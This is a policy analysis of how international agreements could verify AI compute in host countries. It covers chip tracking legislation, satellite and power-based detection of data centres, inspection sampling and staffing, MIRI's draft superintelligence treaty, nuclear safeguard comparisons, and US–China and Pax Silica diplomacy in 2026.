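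The Chip Security Act is less demanding than the publicity suggests. It would let the Commerce Department choose between site inspections, statements from companies and location signals. The original deadline was 180 days after enactment, but the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits. This criticism is fair, but the department could fix the problem in its regulations.

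The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before it becomes compulsory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations also oppose deploying it. Nvidia's decision in November weakens the claim of infeasibility, though a tool on 100,000 chips is far short of one on every exported chip.

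A better objection is that foreign governments may distrust chips that send location data to an American company. Transformer describes the fear that some would turn to Huawei instead. As with export licences, that threat is most believable for small government clusters. A Gulf company that has already accepted American audits gives up little more by accepting a location check.

### Finding sites from above

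Large data centres are easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find and measure them. They use news reports and permits to work out the approximate location, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A factory could have any one of these, but the combination usually indicates a data centre. Dated images also show when builders cleared the land and put the roofs on. Drones with thermal cameras can sometimes show whether a site is running, but flying one abroad normally requires the host country's permission.

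The analysts estimate computing power from the heat that a site can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document implied about 212 MW. The analysts then convert cooling capacity into IT load, and IT load into chips:

number of chips = IT load ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

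An H100 draws 0.7 kW. Including its share of the rest of the server raises that to about 1.28 kW, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computer equipment, which brings the total to about 1.45 kW per GPU. A building with 100 MW of IT load would therefore hold about 69,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of the figures it could compare them with. The analysts expect four in five of their IT load estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These numbers somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data. Confusing one type of equipment with another can cause a much larger error. The analysts first estimated 1.5 GW for one building at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers.

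An error of 1.4-fold in either direction would put the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi between 180,000 and 350,000 H100-equivalents. An estimate this rough is enough to show that a site can train a very large model, but it can't replace a count, because the difference between the two figures is as large as a frontier-scale cluster.

Coverage is the bigger limitation. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its directory included 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The directory misses many sites below 100 MW, some buildings have no visible cooling equipment, and permit documents are much harder to obtain in some countries than in others. Even a perfect image often doesn't show who is using the data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that public lists of data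 centres vary in completeness and accuracy, and describes satellite images as a valuable independent check on them.

A hostile or secretive host can't easily prevent this kind of analysis, which is its great advantage over inspection. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in China. The UAE's planned underground halls could be harder to analyse.

Electricity records could substitute where images fail, but they have a similar size limit. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate of around 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which use most of their power for ordinary computing. A small grid makes the search easier. In Kenya, 10 MW is nearly 0.5% of peak demand, and the utility would know which customer was using it. A foreign inspector would still have to ask the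 Kenyan government for the records.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips and using searches for secret buildings as a backup, though they say such searches may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. A site with 50,000 H100s would be around 75 MW, not far below the size at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes patchy. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

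### Ten campuses or a thousand small sites

Suppose an agreement covers 10 GW of AI data centres full of H100s. At a little over 1.5 kW of site power per chip, including efficient cooling, a 1 GW campus holds about 650,000 chips and a 10 MW site about 6,500. Ten of the campuses would hold about 6.5 million chips in total, as would a thousand of the small sites, but inspectors would have a hundred times as many places to visit if the chips were in the small sites.

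Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. If 1% of a site's chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. A campus needs almost the same size sample as a small site, so checking a hundred times as many sites separately takes a hundred times as many samples.

The staff estimate in the table is based on a visit to each campus and small site every three months. A campus visit takes five inspectors six days, including travel, and a small-site visit takes two inspectors three days. Each inspector works 200 days a year.

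| | Ten 1 GW campuses | A thousand 10 MW sites |
|---|---|---|
| H100s per site | 650,000 | 6,500 |
| Time for one site to complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4–5 days | 15 months |
| Chips to check in each round | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Inspectors needed | 6 | 120 |
| Host governments | 10 at most | Possibly dozens |

A staff of 120 is plausible. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a few hundred inspectors to cover more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. But the agency had decades to train them, and few people today know both AI clusters and inspection work. Most of those who do probably work for the companies that an inspectorate would inspect.

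Inspectors could save a lot of effort by treating the thousand sites as one pool. A sample of 300 chips from all 6.5 million would reveal a 1% overall shortage just as reliably, and inspectors would have to visit only about 260 sites. They would still need the right to enter all thousand, since nobody should know in advance which sites will be sampled.

Host consent is a bigger problem than travel because every additional host is another government that may have a dispute with the inspectors' home countries in a given year. If each government had an independent 95% chance of admitting inspectors that year, the chance that all of them would do so would be 60% with ten governments and 13% with forty. Real decisions aren't independent, and inspectors can learn something from a refusal, but adding hosts still makes a refusal more likely.

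Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is easier if compute stays in fewer countries, and they suggest that export controls could help keep it there. They note that people elsewhere could still use the chips through the cloud, but concede that tighter controls could reduce American influence and speed up China's own chip production. The Indian or Brazilian government would add that renting compute located in Virginia gives it none of the powers of a host state.

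The number of sites matters more than the number of countries, at least for counting chips. Ten large campuses in ten countries need ten agreements, but a few inspectors can cover them and satellites can monitor them all. A thousand small sites in one country need a large staff, even though one agreement covers them. The Gulf's plans look more like the large campuses. India's pool of subsidised chips and Cassava's five African clusters look more like the scattered small sites, but they are so small that an inspectorate could reasonably leave them until last.

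### Checking what the chips do

Scher and Thiergart describe a basic inspection that needs no new technology. Inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the registry, and if visits are too infrequent, cameras monitor the halls between them. This confirms that the declared chips are there, but not what they are computing.

For that, an operator could log every job, in addition to any reports it makes as a cloud company. Inspectors would verify enough of the log to show that the remaining chip time was too little for a forbidden training run. This is called compute accounting. H100s running at 40% of their top speed need about 69 million chip-hours for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A 1 GW campus supplies 5.7 billion chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for almost 99% of them to rule out a run of that size.

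A 10 MW site supplies 57 million chip-hours a year, less than one run at that threshold needs. Inspectors could leave it out of the accounting if it worked alone, but they would have to count it with other sites if developers could train across them efficiently. At the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, even a single 10 MW site would need checking, since it could complete a run in about six weeks.

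Inspectors can test a log by repeating a random part of the recorded work and comparing the results. Repeating 1% of the work at a gigawatt campus would require another 10 MW data centre, with 6,500 H100s running all the time. Both sides would have to trust that data centre with the developer's code and data.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to compare six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

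- Security features inside the chips could record traces of their activity for confidential analysis. They would reveal the most, but insecure chips might need replacing.
- Network taps, which are devices that both sides have examined, could copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. Inspectors could add some versions to existing clusters, while the strongest need redesigned hardware.
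- Sensors could measure power use and similar signals, to check that the declared jobs add up to the site's total activity.
- Whistleblower programmes could reward and protect employees who report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- National intelligence agencies could gather evidence without the host's agreement, although other countries would find it hard to check.

Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the system could still work if one failed. The last three layers are available now, but the first three still need years of development and testing. Nobody can give an error rate for a whistleblower programme, which depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

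The prospects for whistleblowing vary a good deal between overseas sites. At Stargate UAE, employees of several companies from different countries would work in or around the same buildings, so it would be hard to keep a violation secret among a few people. But a foreign technician whose visa depends on the employer takes a large risk by reporting anything. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would have to offer them a safe place to live as well as a way to report violations.

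Less intrusive checks could work for sites that are only supposed to run finished models. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for sending answers to users but not for the constant exchange of data that training needs. Inspectors would check the cabling and network equipment without seeing any code. This would suit a cloud region in Querétaro or Johannesburg if the operator was willing to give up using the same chips for training.

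Scher and Thiergart also suggest using power and network measurements to learn what normal work looks like. The operator would briefly show inspectors the code for a harmless job so that they could match it to its measurements, and could then keep the code for sensitive jobs private. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years, but are unsure how reliably it would distinguish one kind of work from another. That would be much harder if a state were hiding something than it has been in experiments so far.

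Each of these methods gives inspectors some access that a government or company might fear. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets and concentrate power with whoever runs it. They want several parties to approve any enforcement action, especially if the same device can both monitor a chip and switch it off. Host states have good reason to insist on shared approval, because a foreign supplier has already suspended an Indian refinery's email.

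### Monitoring from the start, and neutral ground

Most of the planned capacity in the Gulf and India has not been built, so governments can still have monitoring equipment designed into it, a chance they have largely missed in Virginia. Including separate power meters, cameras and space for network taps in the original design is much cheaper than adding them to halls full of working servers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure monitoring processor inside a tamper-proof case would take one or two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. If work started now, the processors could be ready in 2028 or 2029, in time for later phases at Abu Dhabi and Visakhapatnam but not for the first two Emirati buildings.

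The United States could require such equipment as a condition of chip licences, and a host could require it in a building permit. Neither is likely to do so for a treaty that doesn't exist, but the same meters would help the host check electricity bills and the United States look for unauthorised tenants. Scher and Thiergart advise against placing AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where no government would want foreign inspectors. The UAE's plan for separate military sites would therefore also make inspections easier.

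New host countries could also house the data centre that repeats part of the declared work, which Scher and Thiergart suggest building in a neutral country. The UAE would be a poor choice because of its close partnership with Washington and the recent Iranian attacks. Chile and Kenya are more plausible, since both have American and Chinese operators and neither is central to the AI race. Either grid could handle the 10 MW needed to check a gigawatt campus. Getting Washington and Beijing to trust the same chips would be much harder, and Scher and Thiergart expect it could take years of joint work.

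## International agreements and the host states

The lower the limit an agreement sets on the size of AI training runs, the more governments it needs. About 8,000 H100s running all year at 40% of top speed can complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so Yotta in India could exceed that limit, but Cassava's planned South African site could not. About 80 of these chips could complete 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the same time. A well-funded university could own that many, so with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nearly every country would have to take part or go without the chips.

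### Two countries, a club or everyone

The smallest agreement worth having would be between the United States and China, which have about 82% of the world's AI compute on their territory by Epoch AI's estimates. Both governments could also bind their companies abroad. If American companies run 48% of the compute in other countries and Chinese companies 1%, as Richardson and colleagues' investment figures suggest, the deal would cover

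0.82 + 0.18 × 0.49 ≈ 91%.

The remaining 9% was about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. This compute is spread across Europe, Japan, the Gulf, India and elsewhere, but a single site with 0.6% of it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year.

Only the United States and China could block such a deal, but host states could obstruct it. Chinese inspectors could not enter Google's campus at Visakhapatnam without India's consent, and an Indian court might order Google's subsidiary to serve a customer that the deal excluded. Local owners such as Reliance and Humain would gain the customers that American and Chinese operators had to refuse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.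 In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that without worldwide enforcement the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

A club of chip suppliers and host states could close much of that gap. The suppliers would sell chips only to hosts that accepted conditions such as reporting or inspections. This approach suits the supply chain because a few companies dominate it. Scher and colleagues point to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, the Dutch lithography company ASML, and the two or three companies that make most of the memory AI chips need. However, a supplier without a substitute could undermine the club's rules by continuing to sell to everyone.

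Such a club could hardly limit training without China, though, because American developers would not stop at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP while Chinese developers carried on. It is better suited to preventing chip diversion, protecting model weights and finding out who uses the chips.

A near-universal treaty would avoid this problem by including all the rivals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, combines principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. But a treaty can give dozens of governments a veto. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

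| Agreement | Share of AI compute covered | Who could block it | What a host gains by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China deal | 82% by territory, about 91% with their companies abroad | The US or China | Customers that American and Chinese operators must refuse |
| Club without China | 72–90%, depending on which hosts join | The US, or a supplier without a substitute | Chinese tenants and no inspections, but probably only Chinese chips |
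| Near-universal treaty | Nearly all, if states declare honestly | Any state whose ratification the text requires | Developers with nowhere else to train |

A single country that stays out of a near-universal treaty could gain the most from it, because it could charge a great deal for training that every other country had banned. The treaty therefore needs a way to stop non-members from getting chips, and even with broad membership it still needs chip suppliers to cooperate.

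### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft agreement would begin with the United States and China and then bring in nearly every other country. It rests on the view that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that governments should therefore stop progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers find out how.

The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU's higher threshold and a hundredth of California's. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train one further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. For any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. A start-up in Bengaluru with 100 H100s would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in three days. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical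 technology and self-driving cars.

The agreement would require any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but the agreement's technical body could order a country to merge its sites if there were too many to monitor. Large campuses like the one in Abu Dhabi could stay where they are, but India might have to move some of the chips in its scattered national pool.

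Hardware limits alone would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited parts of this research, so even a country with no AI data centre would have to enforce these bans at its universities.

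An Executive Council made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement. Each would have a veto, and they could add other members if both agreed. Other states could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would need only the Council's agreement to take effect. Kenya could therefore join and later have its obligations changed without having voted on the change.

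Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues say that members could ban this too. If there were credible evidence that a non-member was working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force.

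The draft agreement defines work on superintelligence broadly, presuming that any unauthorised training run above its limits has that aim. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi could exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under three hours. A government outside the agreement could therefore risk being attacked for training a model that would have been unremarkable in 2025.

Leaving would also be expensive. A member would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or destroy its large chip clusters. If the UAE left, it would lose most of the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the first phase of Stargate UAE.

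Scher and colleagues also mention, but do not adopt, the idea of moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew. That would give host states unusual power. But even a tenth of American compute in January 2026 was about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what the finished Abu Dhabi buildings can hold. Each superpower would also have to trust the host to act against the other.

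MIRI acknowledges that there is no political will for the agreement. It argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these costs. A government that puts the risk much lower has little reason to accept them, especially if it sees AI as its best route to economic growth. The draft could also come too late, because it mainly controls training. If existing models could already automate much of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used finished models, which would mean close monitoring of the inference sites in Querétaro and Johannesburg.

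### Is it better to have compute in few countries or many?

An agreement is easier to negotiate and check when advanced chips are concentrated in a few countries. MIRI lists keeping these chips and their supply chains in a small group of countries among the steps governments could take now, and warns that delay will leave more hardware to find. MIRI is right about monitoring, but this step would mean India and Brazil giving up data centres today for the sake of a treaty that may never exist.

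However, hosting gives a state a reason to join an agreement. A state with a large campus needs replacements and new chips, which suppliers can make conditional on compliance, whereas a country without AI chips loses little by refusing. Governments may also enforce rules more willingly if they helped to write them. That is a good reason to give more countries a vote, but not more chips, since a state can vote on a treaty without having a data centre.

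Location may matter less than either side assumes, because whoever controls chip production decides where new chips go. At the current rate of growth, the chips installed today will soon be a small part of the total. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

Which side is right depends on the limit. Under a fixed ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 80 unaccounted-for chips in any country remain a problem for as long as they work. Under an agreement that covered only the largest runs of the day and raised its threshold as they grew, those chips could soon be too few to matter. The looser agreement would rely mainly on control of the factories, while the strict one would need the help of almost every host state.

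### What hosts could ask for

Host governments have shown more interest in getting chips than in signing treaties, so their past deals are the best guide to what they would want. The UAE made large concessions to Washington to get its chips, and would presumably expect at least as much in return for admitting foreign inspectors.

The most obvious request is a guaranteed supply of compute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a precedent in Kazakhstan, where it owns a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. A similar reserve of compute, equal to 1% of the world's total in January 2026, would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than twelve times Cassava's planned fleet. It would cost about $4.5 billion at Abu Dhabi prices, which a group of rich countries could afford. But unlike uranium, chips lose most of their value within about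 five years, so members would have to keep paying for new ones.

Hosts would also want access to the best permitted models, with some protection against a sudden cut-off like the one Nayara Energy suffered. A local copy of the weights would give the most protection, but the developer would have another copy to guard. A contract that requires several months' notice before a cut-off and lets the customer move to another provider would give less protection but avoid the extra copy.

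MIRI models its Executive Council on the IAEA's board, but the board is larger, with 35 member states from every region. Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it can respond quickly when the technology changes. One compromise would be to keep the American and Chinese vetoes over training limits but require the consent of most host states for changes to inspections. This would give hosts a say over inspections on their territory without slowing emergency changes to the limits.

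Security guarantees may be the hardest to provide. A register of AI sites also gives attackers a list of targets, a risk that Iran's attacks on Amazon will have shown to Gulf governments. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them every January. An AI agreement could protect sites that a host had declared and opened to inspection. MIRI's draft, by contrast, bars members from retaliating against justified strikes on suspected violators. A promise of protection would also bind only members, so the UAE would gain much less from it if Iran stayed out.

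### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Host states would find a similar bargain in MIRI's draft agreement, which lets members own AI chips if inspectors can check how the chips are used.

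The nuclear system also has a precedent for including Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it allows inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

The comparison is weaker on the reward for joining. A country that wants nuclear power needs a reactor on its own territory or close by, and so needs a supplier, but people can use an AI model from the other side of the world. A state that refuses inspections may therefore lose its data centres and still have most of the benefits of AI, unless members also cut it off from their cloud services. That would hurt ordinary users and, if China were not a member, might push the country towards Chinese suppliers.

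Nuclear inspectors also have a more stable threshold. The IAEA has long treated 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If the compute needed for a given AI capability kept falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> in five years, which is below the level where MIRI's monitoring begins. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but governments would find papers and ideas much harder to track than plutonium.

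The NPT has succeeded despite some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. MIRI argues that one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal, which is why its proposed agreement treats non-members harshly. A more modest agreement, for example to report large training runs, could tolerate a few holdouts.

India's experience with nuclear export controls may matter most to the other hosts. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict nuclear exports. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other large countries may conclude that they can refuse to sign an agreement and wait until suppliers want their business, but Kenya and Chile could not count on the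 same treatment.

MIRI's draft AI agreement is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in that its training limits would apply equally to the United States, China and host states such as the UAE. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and many other members complain that the five haven't kept that promise. The United States and China would give up the most under MIRI's draft, though they would also decide when the limits end.

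### The state of negotiations

No government has formally proposed anything close to MIRI's draft. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. Separately, the United States has formed a group of suppliers and host states that does not include China.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) puts the next round in November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, not a reference to the superhuman systems that worry MIRI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit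 produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with Vladimir Putin. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reported that Xi had called for closer coordination on AI in the Asia-Pacific, while US officials said Trump did not plan to bring up Nvidia. The three leaders announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks but remained divided over trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). No deal on chips emerged, and on the same day the US Commerce Department issued its rule against large-scale renting to Chinese companies.

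The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

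These steps resemble the first stages of the path MIRI sketches towards its agreement, such as a joint declaration on prohibited uses and secure communication between officials. In the next stages, which are much harder, each country would tell the other the location and size of its data centres and give notice of big training runs. Many American-run sites are in host states, so those governments would have an interest in what Washington disclosed.

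The United States launched Pax Silica, the group of suppliers and hosts, in December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to semiconductors. On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen summit, ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

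The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure, and promised to protect them together. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes its purpose as combating unauthorised transfer and misuse. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that it proposes five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. As reported, the declaration contains no limit on training and no right of inspection.

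Pax Silica is therefore an early and incomplete version of the supplier-and-host club. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which have the most control over chip production, have not signed, and neither has Saudi Arabia, despite Humain's plans for 6 GW. Singapore signed, and four days later the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bought by Singaporean companies. Membership evidently doesn't guarantee easier access to chips, so other hosts have less reason to join.

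Countries in the global South have more influence in the United Nations, where each has a vote in the General Assembly. Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations on the August 2025 resolution that created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. The resolution scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. As chair of the BRICS group in 2025, Brazil called for the UN to take the central role in AI governance. In February 2026, India became the first developing country to host a summit in the main international series on AI.

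These forums are the obvious places for hosts to ask for a share of compute and a say in the rules, but they can't limit a training run or send inspectors to a data centre. The United States told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and South Africa all have a voice at the UN, but none signed the San Francisco Declaration.
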